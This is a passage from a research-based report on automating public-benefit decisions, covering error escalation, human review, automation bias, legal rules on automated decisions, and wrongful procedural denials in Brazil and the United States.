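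A rule that escalates incomplete applications misses complete ones with rare facts, as well as those where a language model has filled a blank with an invented value. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of document-reading software, therefore distinguishes a field that is empty in the document from one that the software failed to return, and counts omitted and invented values separately. An agency can add a second rule that escalates a file when an extracted value doesn't appear in the document's text, which Jin and colleagues treat as a strong sign of error. This second rule won't catch a real figure taken from the wrong line.

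A novelty detector measures how much a new application differs from earlier ones. It might count the similar files in the archive and send an application to a caseworker if there are fewer than 20. Suppose it flags 80% of the unusual cases and 5% of the ordinary ones. Caseworkers get 875 extra files containing about 130 errors, whereas 875 files chosen at random would contain about 30. But more than half of the flagged files are ordinary, and the automated system would have decided most of the flagged unusual ones correctly.

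Novelty detectors are good at finding unfamiliar documents. In invoice tests by Jin and colleagues, the number of earlier documents with a similar layout best predicted whether a value was correct. Jin and colleagues, who work for a bank in Singapore, consider weakness on new layouts a mild limitation because banks keep receiving the same forms. A benefits office may get letters, some handwritten, from thousands of small employers, so more of its documents will stay unfamiliar.

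A detector that uses only the applicant's data can miss a change in the law, because the application looks the same as last year's. Training software to recognise the model's past mistakes doesn't solve this. Doku's detector, tested on film ratings, ranked a large error above an ordinary prediction 71% of the time on training data but only 61% to 62% on new data.

An agency can partly repair the scores by checking a few documents of each new type. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that was trained on business documents and scores extracted values. Of the values it scored at 0.90 or higher, 94.5% were right on documents similar to the training set, but only 81.9% on shareholding notices. A second score, for whether the software had found the right place on the page, also did badly on the notices. After training on about 120 checked fields, equivalent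 to ten twelve-field forms, the chance that it ranked a correct location above a wrong one rose from 64% to 91%. The researchers work for a company that sells such systems, but they report their failures on unfamiliar forms in detail.

### Disagreement between models

An agency can also have two models process the same application and escalate it if they disagree. Asking one model five times is much less useful, because it may repeat the same mistake each time. Kumar gave GPT-4o two prompts for each invoice. One asked for a particular field, which makes the model more likely to invent an answer, and the other asked what the document contained, which makes it more likely to overlook small details. Adding a comparison of the two answers to the other warning signs reduced the risk of accepting wrong values by about a third, averaged across thresholds.

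Jin and colleagues combined a second model with checks on legibility, layout and content. When errors were limited to 10% of accepted fields, this method could accept 49% to 72% of all fields automatically, compared with 0.1% to 7% using stated confidence alone. With a 5% limit, it accepted 28% to 68%. Both error limits seem high for a benefit decision, which may depend on several fields.

Sending a file to a caseworker when two models disagree doesn't catch mistakes that both models make. Suppose a second model disagrees with the first on half of its 190 errors in ordinary cases, but on only 30 of its 150 errors in unusual ones, because both learned from the same old files. If it also disagrees on 2% of the correct decisions, caseworkers get about 318 extra files, including 125 with errors. The other 120 errors in unusual cases go through because the models agree.

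### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses checked cases to put a statistical limit on errors. In its original form, the software gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set contains both "eligible" and "ineligible", the agency can send the case to a caseworker. Jin and colleagues use a related method that sets a threshold directly. They set aside checked fields, try different thresholds, and keep one only if a statistical test shows that errors among the accepted fields stay below the limit.

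The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones set aside. It also limits only the average error rate across all cases. If an agency set a limit of 5%, the 10,000 cases in the earlier example would meet it without any reviews, since only 3.4% of the decisions are wrong. The 30% error rate among unusual cases would not violate the guarantee.

Applying the limit to each group closes this gap, but the agency then needs checked files from every group. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 5%, it needs at least 59 randomly chosen files with no errors. Carmen's group may never be that large. If 2% of applicants have no address, 5% have irregular pay and 10% have a two-word surname, and these traits are independent, only one applicant in 10,000 has all three. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check fairness only for broad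 groups, which leaves differences between smaller subgroups unaddressed.

### Objections to group-specific thresholds

With group-specific thresholds, the agency requires higher confidence to automate decisions for a group with more errors. If the scores don't separate right from wrong decisions within the group, the agency has to review everyone in it. In the example, this means 500 reviews and 150 corrected errors, assuming caseworkers make no mistakes. This method finds more errors per review (0.3) than the novelty detector, but only because the agency already knows which cases belong to the group.

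The legal objection to separate thresholds is that two people with the same score get different treatment because of their group. American courts apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race, and European data-protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. An agency runs less legal risk if it defines groups by facts that affect the evidence, such as irregular pay or a foreign document. Even these facts can be proxies for a protected characteristic, since people with foreign documents are more likely to be immigrants. But a single threshold also affects groups unequally if it gives one group 15 times the error rate of another.

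The fairness objection is that people in some groups may wait longer because their applications are more often sent to caseworkers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so declining to decide their cases automatically can add to the disadvantages they already have. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its own method. If every group has the same error limit, groups with more errors get fewer automatic answers, so the paper advises monitoring both the error rate and the rate of automatic answers for each group.

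An agency generally can't have both equal escalation rates across groups and a confidence score that is well calibrated within each group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) shows that escalation rates are equal at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of the group. But if unusual cases really are harder for the software, a score that is well calibrated within each group must be lower for them on average, so a larger share of them will fall below any threshold high enough to catch their errors.

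Extra escalation only delays applicants the software would have approved, but it may lead a caseworker to grant benefits the software would have refused. An agency can therefore apply the stricter threshold only to refusals. Suppose the software refuses 200 of the 500 unusual applicants, 90 of them wrongly, and approves the other 300, 60 of them wrongly. Reviewing only the refusals takes 200 reviews instead of 500 and can correct all 90 wrongful refusals without delaying any approvals. The agency would still pay for the 60 wrongful approvals.

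## How well caseworkers review the cases they receive

A caseworker who opens Carmen Ortiz Bello's file can do several things the software can't. She can phone Carmen and ask what happened to the job the payroll database still lists. If Carmen has no final pay stub, the caseworker can accept a text message from the caterer. She can recognise that someone who sleeps in her car and collects her mail every second week has a good reason for missing a letter, even if the form has no code for it. She can also correct the record so that Carmen doesn't face the same mismatch when she renews her benefit.

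Each of these takes time, information and authority.

| Task | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the applicant | Several calls, if the first goes unanswered | A working number and the reason the software stopped the file | To keep the case open while she waits |
| Accept other evidence | To read it and judge it | Which substitutes the rules allow | To accept it without a supervisor |
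| Recognise an unlisted circumstance | To read the whole file | The program's rarer routes | To depart from the calculated result |
| Correct a record | To trace the wrong entry | Where the entry came from | To change it, or to get its owner to change it |

Caseworkers who have all three still make mistakes, and if one is missing, a review can leave a wrong result in place. British officials had no authority to move a salary from one Universal Credit period to another, and Marie Noon said the Michigan staff she phoned knew nothing about the program she needed.

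### Wrongful denials by staff and by software in Brazil

Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), checked denials made by both staff and software at INSS, the social security institute. According to the news agency Folhapress, the auditors found that 13.20% of the manual denials from 2023 were improper, compared with 10.94% of the automated denials from January to May 2024. Aroldo Cedraz, the court's minister in charge of the case, said both rates were above the acceptable maximum.

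These figures don't show that the software is more accurate than the staff, because they cover different periods and different kinds of cases. INSS was automating quickly, and ran 70% more automated analyses in 2023 than in 2022. Applications with complex documents go to staff, and the auditors expected automation to leave staff with a growing share of difficult cases. The invented figures below show how much the difference in cases could affect the comparison.

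| | Wrong denials, simple cases | Wrong denials, hard cases | Hard cases as a share of denials | Wrong denials overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5% | 15% | 82% | 13.2% |
| Software | 8% | 25% | 17% | 10.9% |

Here staff do better than the software on both kinds of case, yet their overall rate is worse, and the totals match the court's.

The software's rate of wrong denials may also be an underestimate. In another 28.64% of the automated denials, the auditors found inconsistencies that could lead to a wrong denial. If 8% of those denials were wrong, the software's rate would equal the staff's.

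Both percentages are shares of denials, so they don't measure an eligible person's chance of being turned away. A reviewer who denies 300 of 1,000 applications and gets 13.2% of those denials wrong turns away about 40 eligible people, while one who denies 450 of 1,000 and gets 10.94% wrong turns away about 49. The auditors also left out some benefits, including disability and social assistance, because they were short of staff and time.

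Even so, about one in eight manual denials was improper, so we can't assume that a person will get the decision right. If INSS sent every doubtful case to the same staff under the same conditions, many eligible people would probably still be refused.

INSS replied that it gets about 92% of its decisions right. That figure comes from its internal quality program, Supertec, whose reviewers upheld the final decision in 91.8% of nearly 30,000 cases, including some that needed adjustments. This can be consistent with the court's finding, because if half of all decisions are denials and 13% of those are wrong, wrongful denials make up only 6.5% of all decisions. INSS (2026) also reports a stricter measure, its "conformity index", which was 84% for 2025.

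### Targets that reward a quick refusal

INSS staff have output targets that affect their pay. Imenes (2025) reports that Cedraz warned that counting completed cases can lead employees to deny an application because denial looks like the quickest solution. Staff earn no extra points for explaining a refusal properly or communicating with the applicant, though both make a case more complex.

Suppose a caseworker earns one point for each finished case, and that she can deny an application from the file alone in 20 minutes but needs 50 to phone the applicant and read what the applicant sends. In a seven-hour day, she can earn 21 points by denying applications from the file or 8 by contacting applicants. The court told INSS to match its targets, and the points it gives for requesting more information, to the difficulty of the work.

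In the court's survey, 73% of staff agreed that their workload made it harder to keep up with changes in the law, and 40% said they usually worked beyond their hours to meet their targets. Only 19% said the workload harmed the quality of their analysis. The rest may be right about their own work, but they had little means of knowing. Staff also told the auditors that they had trouble getting answers to technical questions, so they asked colleagues in a WhatsApp group.

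The court and INSS's own auditors had earlier examined how the institute supervises these decisions because, according to TCU's audit report, previous work had found a high risk of irregularities. Imenes reports that 57% of the staff who completed a case in 2021 had none of their cases checked for quality. The others had fewer than two cases checked on average, or 0.2% of what they had completed. At that rate, if a caseworker wrongly denied 50 people in a year, there would be about a one in ten chance that a supervisor checked any of those denials. Supervisors also made mistakes, and in 7.5% of a sample they were wrong about whether to uphold the decision.

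INSS has since put more effort into clearing its queue, which fell from 3.13 million applications in February 2026 to 1.55 million in July (O Popular, 2026). The share of decisions that were denials hardly changed, from 50.3% in 2021 to 49.4% between January and May 2026, because denials and approvals both rose. Monthly denials averaged 668,600, up 66.5% from 2021, and monthly approvals averaged 683,800, up 72.5%. The rise in denials is therefore not enough to confirm the rush to refuse that Cedraz feared, though the totals don't measure whether individual decisions got better or worse.

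In June 2026 the court ruled on another audit, this one of automatic grants. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026), a summary by a Brazilian publisher, explains that the software leaves out any entry with an unresolved problem when it calculates a benefit. An applicant can therefore get less than she is entitled to without learning that a correction would raise the amount. The court gave INSS up to 180 days to start paying the undisputed amount while formally notifying the applicant of the problems. The notice does some of what a caseworker's phone call would do, and the payment gives the applicant money while she looks for the missing papers.

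### When people follow the software and when they resist

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Polish job centres are an extreme example of how rarely staff may change a result. From 2014, their software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019.

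The low rate suggests deference but doesn't prove it. Staff may have agreed with most profiles, lacked the time to question them, or adjusted a person's answers before the software produced the result. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which child-welfare caseworkers manipulated the inputs to a tool they distrusted, and other research in which they openly overrode its mistakes. An agency that counts only overrides would miss the manipulated inputs.

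In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

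Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any experiment. In the second, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, but the civil servants in the third experiment did not. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, had made these civil servants more alert to discrimination.

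These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. The Polish figure counts changes but doesn't show which profiles were wrong. The Dutch experiments compare an algorithm with a human expert, so they would show no automation bias if people trusted both too much. In Allegheny, the researchers knew which scores were wrong, and staff could check the scores against the caller's account and the family's records. A caseworker who sees only "income above limit" and a misread figure has nothing to check the result against.

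The order in which a caseworker sees information may also affect her judgement. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which showing people the model's prediction anchored their judgement to it. An agency could therefore show the caseworker the documents and the reason for the escalation first, and the software's suggested decision only after she has recorded her own.

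Instead of giving caseworkers a score, software can find relevant facts for them, but this also has limits. Using notes from a large Canadian child-welfare agency, Moon and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3.1, and a program that groups texts by topic. The tools could indicate whether a family was progressing towards its agreed goals. They failed to detect the cases that called for a social worker's discretion, where practitioners would have wanted help.

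### Overriding the software at Veterans Affairs

VBA, the agency that grants some survivor claims automatically, also uses a program that calculates disability ratings and warns staff about possible mistakes. For example, it warns them when they are about to count the same disability twice under different diagnoses, which the agency calls pyramiding. Staff can override a warning or a calculated result, but they must give a reason by choosing one from a list, typing one, or doing both, depending on the type of override.

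*Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (VA OIG, 2026) estimates that staff made 50,800 overrides between April and September 2024. The department's inspectors checked a sample of 244.

| Type of override | Estimated number | Not warranted | Warranted but badly justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, start date and extra benefit for housebound veterans | 24,100 | None in a sample of 46 | Not reported |
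| Pyramiding | 25,900 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Re-examinations | 660 | 480 | 20 |

On these estimates, about 90% of all overrides were warranted, but staff handled re-examination warnings badly. One veteran should have had a temporary 100% rating for six months, followed by a 10% rating. The employee overrode the warning, scheduled an unnecessary examination costing $490 and continued the 100% rating, which led to an overpayment of about $16,000. In a pyramiding case, another employee used the same foot pain to support two ratings, and the veteran received about $3,700 too much.

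The 90% depends heavily on the sample of 46 overrides, and finding no errors in a sample that size is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. VBA's own staff examined overrides of the rating calculator in the 2025 fiscal year and found only about 64% accurate, while the inspectors considered all 24 in their sample warranted. If the true rate were 64%, the chance of drawing 24 warranted overrides in a row would be about 1 in 45,000, so the two teams must have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of cases.

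The inspectors sampled only overrides, so they couldn't see how often staff accepted a wrong result, which is where automation bias would show up. The program does have known faults. In 2025 the inspectors had reported that its start-date calculator produced inaccurate dates.

VBA had no published guidance on what a valid justification should contain, and all 31 employees the inspectors asked about it said guidance would help. In January 2018, VBA made its quality teams responsible for reviewing overrides, but it dropped the procedure in February 2019 and the duty in July 2020. One office had over 15,000 overrides waiting for review, and some offices had overrides dating back to 2017. Some staff didn't know that the review tools existed. Others took the lack of feedback as a sign that their overrides were correct.

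When a caseworker is right to override the program but explains the decision badly, the veteran still gets the right result. However, the agency can't tell which of the program's warnings are faulty. VBA has accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations, including written guidance and individual feedback, and plans to finish a new reporting dashboard by the end of 2026.

Stricter rules on justifications could discourage caseworkers from overriding the program's result if the rules apply only to overrides. Caseworkers could accept a result with one click, but to disagree they would have to write a paragraph and risk criticism. An agency can offset this by also asking for a short reason in a sample of the cases where caseworkers accepted the result.

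### How the queue affects the reviewer

Designers of learning-to-defer systems usually assume that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases she receives. Pesenti and colleagues tested this assumption with 226 people. Each person looked at 150 pictures of galaxies that a deferral system had passed on and decided whether each galaxy was smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, while others saw far more of one kind. Those with a lopsided set were less accurate on the more common kind, whichever it was.

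The researchers tentatively suggest that participants expected a more even split, so a long run of the same answer made them doubt correct answers, as students do when many exam answers in a row are C.

Deferral systems can produce such lopsided sets on their own. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class of social media posts rare in the training data, its share of the deferred posts rose from about half to about 90%.

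A similar effect in a benefits office could cause wrongful denials. In the earlier example of approve-only automation, 75% of the applicants left for caseworkers qualified. A caseworker who expected only half to qualify might refuse people she would otherwise have approved. Telling her the usual proportion who qualify could help, if the researchers' explanation is right, but it might also make her less attentive to the applicants who don't. The effect on caseworkers could be smaller or absent, because the galaxy task required no expertise and participants, unlike caseworkers, couldn't phone anyone or check records.

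Accuracy can also change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues propose software that tracks whether an expert's recent decisions were correct and sends her fewer cases when her accuracy falls. It worked better than the standard method in tests with simulated experts. A benefits agency would have trouble using it because the agency may learn only months later, if ever, that a denial was wrong. An applicant's chance of a review would also depend on how tired the caseworkers were. Giving caseworkers breaks and smaller quotas seems a better first response to falling accuracy.

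### When a review counts in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of benefits. National law can authorise fully automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities say that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

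The EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to scores in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a bank with a woman's score, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By similar reasoning, a benefits agency may not be able to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off on every recommendation based on an outside supplier's score. The judgment doesn't set a minimum for how often reviewers must disagree with a score, but a rate as low as Poland's would be relevant evidence.

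The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", which depends partly on how far profiling produced the result. The Act allows fully automated decisions in more cases than before but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. People must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

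Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override their output. The Act also requires agencies to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lawmakers postponed the start of these duties for benefit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act generally doesn't treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so many current benefit systems may fall outside Article 14, though Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to them.

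These laws set conditions for the reviewer and the system, but no maximum error rate. An INSS caseworker who reads the file and has the power to approve it could meet the conditions and still refuse an eligible person because she would lose points for asking for another document.

### The dispute over oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 such policies. He argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review that justification before they go ahead.

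De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about human reviewers from Allegheny County. Full automation would have acted on the wrong scores, whereas staff who were free to disagree avoided some of the damage. The veterans' agency's figures also support this conclusion, since most overrides were warranted even though staff had no guidance and little feedback. A right to human intervention also lets an applicant explain a funeral collection or a job that has ended to a person.

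This evidence doesn't refute Green's argument, because he objects to assuming that reviewers will catch mistakes and doesn't claim that they never do. The Brazilian denials and the many errors that American tax examiners made in 2021 support his objection. The stronger case for human review is that it can work when staff have independent information and the freedom to use it, and an agency can test whether its own staff have both.

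Before launch, the agency could put 50 invented files with known errors into the caseworkers' queue. If caseworkers correct 45 when they have as long as they need, but only 20 under their normal quota, more training is unlikely to help much, and the agency has to lower the quota or send caseworkers fewer cases.

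## Deadlines and procedural denials

An agency can forbid its software to find anyone ineligible and still let it deny people who qualify. The software requests a document from the applicant, sets a deadline, and closes the application if no reply is recorded by then. Nobody has decided whether the applicant qualifies, so a rule that sends doubtful eligibility decisions to a caseworker never applies.

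### How the clock closes a file

Suppose that on 1 March the software sends Carmen Ortiz Bello a request for her last pay stub, due 31 March. She collects her mail on the 12th, and the caterer takes two weeks to find the stub. On the 29th she uploads a photo of it under "other documents", because the form has no slot for a job that has ended. On 1 April the software checks the income field, finds it empty and closes the case. An employee opens the "other documents" folder on 4 April and files the stub under income, three days after the case was closed.

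Carmen answered 17 days after she got the letter, two days before the deadline. But the software counted from the day it printed the letter to the day someone filed her answer.

The eligibility model may have given her a 0.90 probability of qualifying, high enough in the earlier cost calculation to send her case to a caseworker. But the routine that closes overdue files doesn't use this probability. It runs every night and checks only whether the deadline has passed and the field is blank. Medicare's pilot has a similar gap for requests with missing information.

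Procedural refusals can far outnumber findings of ineligibility. NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* reports that Los Angeles County approved 43.5% of SNAP applications in 2018–2019. It denied 33.7% for a missed interview, 8.3% for missing proof of income and 6.5% because the household was ineligible. Missed interviews made up about 60% of the denials. The share may be lower elsewhere, as Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2025) cite earlier work that attributes up to half of all SNAP denials to missed interviews. Some applicants denied on procedural grounds would have been found ineligible anyway, or stopped replying because they had found a job.

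### Brazil's automatic deadline

In Brazil, INSS also lets software enforce its deadlines. The federal comptroller, CGU, examined how this works for a benefit paid to disabled people on low incomes. According to CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), the software closes an application if all four of these conditions hold:

- INSS sent its last request for papers more than 35 days ago
- the applicant has not since booked an appointment to hand them in
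- she has not tried to book one and failed
- she chose to follow her case online or by telephone.

The third condition sensibly protects people who couldn't get an appointment. But the list doesn't mention papers uploaded by the applicant, although INSS instructs its staff to look for new attachments before closing a case. The audit doesn't establish whether another part of the system catches these uploads, or how many people had sent their papers before the software refused their applications.

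When the software closes a case, it also cancels any medical examination or social assessment the applicant is waiting for. An applicant with a missing paper can therefore lose the appointment at which an official would have assessed her disability.

From January to July 2022 the software refused an average of 342 applications a month for this benefit because of an unanswered request, and from August to December it refused an average of 9,019 a month. Over the year it made 47,499 of these refusals, or 43.5% of the total on this ground. Refusals by staff for the same reason also more than tripled between the two periods, so automation doesn't explain the whole increase. The software refused another 70,481 people for missing a medical examination or a social assessment. Together, these procedural grounds accounted for 26% of the 454,266 automatic denials of the benefit that year.

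CGU and INSS disagreed about whether the rules allow this. INSS's general instruction gives applicants at least 30 days from the day they learn of a request, and the same again if they request an extension and give a reason. After that, INSS must decide the case on the merits if the file and its own databases contain enough information. If they don't, it may close the case as withdrawn, but only 75 days after the applicant learned of the request. CGU pointed out that the software doesn't assess the merits or wait 75 days.

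INSS replied that 35 days allows five for the message to arrive and 30 for the answer. It said the longer period was for special cases, such as a representative who hasn't proved she is allowed to act for the applicant. INSS can't reopen a case it has closed as withdrawn, so it waits longer before closing one. It asked CGU to drop the recommendation.

CGU agreed that 35 days met the minimum for a reply but kept its recommendation in a softer form, asking INSS to reconsider whether its rules conflict. CGU's reading is better because, even if the 75 days apply only to special cases, the instruction requires INSS to decide other cases on the information it has, and the software doesn't check that information. CGU suggested having the software pass the file on for such a decision instead of refusing it.

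The auditors did not work out how many of the 47,499 people qualified. They acknowledged that automatic deadlines save staff time on work that seems fairly simple.

### Indiana's move to call centres

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) measured how enrolment changed.

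Before the change, each family had a local caseworker who guided it through the process. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees then moved to IBM's call centres, where the computer put tasks in a queue and callers reached a different person every time. Applicants also had to resend their papers for IBM to scan. By early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents, and a single missing document could cause a denial. Staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices didn't specify what the mistake was. Some workers recommended early denials to make their own processing times look better. One woman lost her benefits for missing a renewal interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, although she had called to explain.

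The state, not IBM, made the final eligibility decisions throughout. This did not stop the losses, because an official who receives a file marked incomplete has little reason to think the missing papers arrived.

Indiana introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. It then halted the rollout because of the problems, leaving 33 of its 92 counties under the old system. This let Wu and Meyer compare the two groups before and after the change. They excluded the two most populous counties, which had never switched and were unlike the rest. Trends in food assistance had been almost the same in both groups for 18 years before the rollout, and unemployment trends remained similar afterwards, so the 2008 recession is unlikely to explain the difference.

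The researchers linked state records on nearly 3 million recipients to their tax records, so they could see who joined and who left as well as how many people were enrolled. The table shows falls relative to the counties that kept their caseworkers. SNAP enrolment was rising in those counties because of the recession, so actual enrolment fell by less than the table shows.

| | SNAP | TANF | Medicaid |
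|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between renewals | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Fall in enrolment after one year | 15% | 24% | 4% |
| Rise in the share leaving each month (percentage points) | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.04, possibly chance |
| Difference six years after the rollout | 3% lower, possibly chance | None | 2% lower |

New enrolment fell by similar amounts in TANF, SNAP and Medicaid, so most of the difference between the programs came from people leaving. TANF families had to renew most often, so they had the most chances to miss a deadline or lose a document. They were also poorer on average, which could have been the real reason they left. To test this, Wu and Meyer looked at people who received all three benefits before the change. Over three years, TANF enrolment in this group fell by 11.5%, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid by almost nothing. The same people kept one benefit and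 lost another, which suggests that the programs' requirements were the main cause.

Indiana ended IBM's contract in December 2009 and brought back local staff. The gap in TANF eventually closed, probably because the program has time limits and most of the families affected would have left anyway. Medicaid enrolment was still lower four years after the state abandoned the system. This result is the least certain of the three because the counties switched in groups, and when the researchers allowed for that, the fall could have been due to chance.

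### Who stayed out and who dropped out

Economists disagree about whether paperwork helps direct benefits to the people who need them most. It may discourage people with little need, who have better uses for their time, or it may exclude people whose lives are too difficult for them to complete it. In Indiana, it seems to have done both, at different stages.

People who joined SNAP under the new system had earned 8.9% less over the previous three years than comparable newcomers in the other counties, and more of them had a disability in the household. The extra trouble of applying had mainly kept out people who were better off. But at renewal, the system was removing people in greater need. Those who left SNAP had incomes 7.9% lower and disability rates 5.1% higher than those who left in the other counties.

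Wu and Meyer suggest that applications and renewals involve different people. Someone who needs help only briefly may apply once and give up, while the poorest stay enrolled for years and must keep passing renewals. Overall, the people still receiving SNAP were slightly poorer than before the reform. An official who looked only at the current caseload could have concluded that the reform was directing help to the right people, because the figures no longer included those it had removed.

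Some of the people who lost benefits probably didn't qualify. One of the reform's aims was to reduce fraud, and Indiana's SNAP overpayment rate fell sharply relative to the national rate after 2008. But the overpayment figures cover the whole state, so they can't be used to compare the two groups of counties.

The fall of 15% that Wu and Meyer measured is therefore the effect of the whole reform, not a rate of wrongful denial or the effect of a deadline or a missing escalation rule. Indiana took away personal caseworkers, moved help to overloaded telephone lines, changed how it handled documents and became less forgiving of mistakes, all at once. Wu and Meyer can't say how much of the loss a caseworker's check before closure would have prevented.

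### A late interview date in San Francisco

People can also lose their benefits because of a deadline alone. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2020) studied about 40,000 SNAP renewals in San Francisco between 2014 and 2016. Each household had to complete an interview by the end of the month in which its benefits expired. To spread the work evenly, the office assigned interview dates throughout the month by going down a list of case numbers, so each household's date was practically random.

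Households with an interview at the end of the month were 11 percentage points less likely to renew their benefits than those with one at the start, a drop of 22%. Those that failed to renew because of a later interview date lost almost $600 each, on average, over the following year.

People with late interview dates had less time to reschedule if they missed their first interview, though they were no more likely to miss it. The office gave a new appointment to anyone who asked before the month ended, even on the last day, but a household with an interview on the 24th might not hear that it had missed the appointment until the month was nearly over. Earlier voicemails and text messages seemed to reduce the problem.

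Three quarters of these households were soon back on SNAP, and many had probably qualified all along. The office then had to process a new application, and the family didn't get the missed benefits back. A household of four could lose $150 in a week. The remaining quarter stayed off the program for more than a year and could lose up to about $2,000 per person. Homonoff and Somerville cite research that a case that lapses and returns costs up to twice as much to administer as a successful renewal, so closing a file on time can make more work for the office a few weeks later.

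The office had to stagger its interviews because it couldn't hold them all in the first week. It could have kept the interview dates and set each household's deadline the same number of days after its interview. Some households would then have received benefits for a few weeks longer before the office confirmed that they still qualified.

### Letting applicants choose when to call in Los Angeles

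Los Angeles County used to schedule SNAP applicants' first interviews without asking when they were free, and told them the time by post. A caseworker called each applicant up to three times. Applicants who missed the calls had to get through to a call centre to reschedule, and the county denied their applications if they hadn't completed an interview within 30 days.

This was particularly hard on people with jobs. The county approved only about one in three working households, compared with just over half of those without work, and refused many more of the working households for missing an interview. Some working households may have earned too much to qualify, but the county never assessed this for those who missed the interview call. Households without stable housing missed interviews about as often as others.

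Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested a different arrangement on 65,000 people who had applied through a website run by the non-profit Code for America. Everyone still got the usual interview appointment. A randomly chosen group also received a message with a phone number they could call at a time that suited them for an immediate interview with a caseworker.

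| Outcome | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|
| Approved within 30 days | Up 6.2 percentage points (13%) |
| Approved within five days | 28%, compared with 14% |
| Received SNAP at some point within five months | Up 2.2 percentage points (4%) |

The last effect is smaller because some people in the other group applied again or completed their applications late. Most of the people the offer helped got SNAP sooner than they would have without it. About one applicant in 45 got SNAP during those five months only because of the offer. Each additional month of SNAP was worth an average of $450 to the household.

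Only half of the people who received the offer called. Assuming the offer helped only those who called, calling raised their chance of approval within 30 days by about 12 percentage points.

Applicants who used the line still had to complete the same interview and prove the same facts. Giannella and colleagues found that the increase in approvals came entirely from people they estimated to be eligible, and that it was largest among those poor enough for emergency benefits. The line also withstood a sudden rush of applications at the end of 2020, and they found no sign that it took staff away from people with ordinary appointments.

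However, the county had hired more caseworkers during the pandemic, and some of them worked on the phone line. An office that opened a phone line without extra staff might only replace missed appointments with busy lines, as Indiana did. The applicants in the study had also applied online and could receive electronic messages, so the effect could be different for people like Carmen, who may have neither a reliable phone nor a fixed address.

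Of the evidence on deadlines, this experiment comes closest to testing escalation, because it changed only how applicants could reach a caseworker, not the eligibility rules. But applicants had to contact the caseworker themselves, and the county did not test having a caseworker look at every file before closing it.

An applicant who wants more time also needs to reach someone who can grant it. For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, Savin, Freitag and Borus (2026) interviewed 52 specialists who help people claim American disability benefits. The specialists described a telephone system that sent callers away from the office they wanted, and said that cuts to regional offices had made it harder to get errors corrected. The interviews took place at 32 organisations that represent claimants, so they can't show how common these problems are. People without a representative may have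 fared worse.

### Medicaid renewals and the new work requirement

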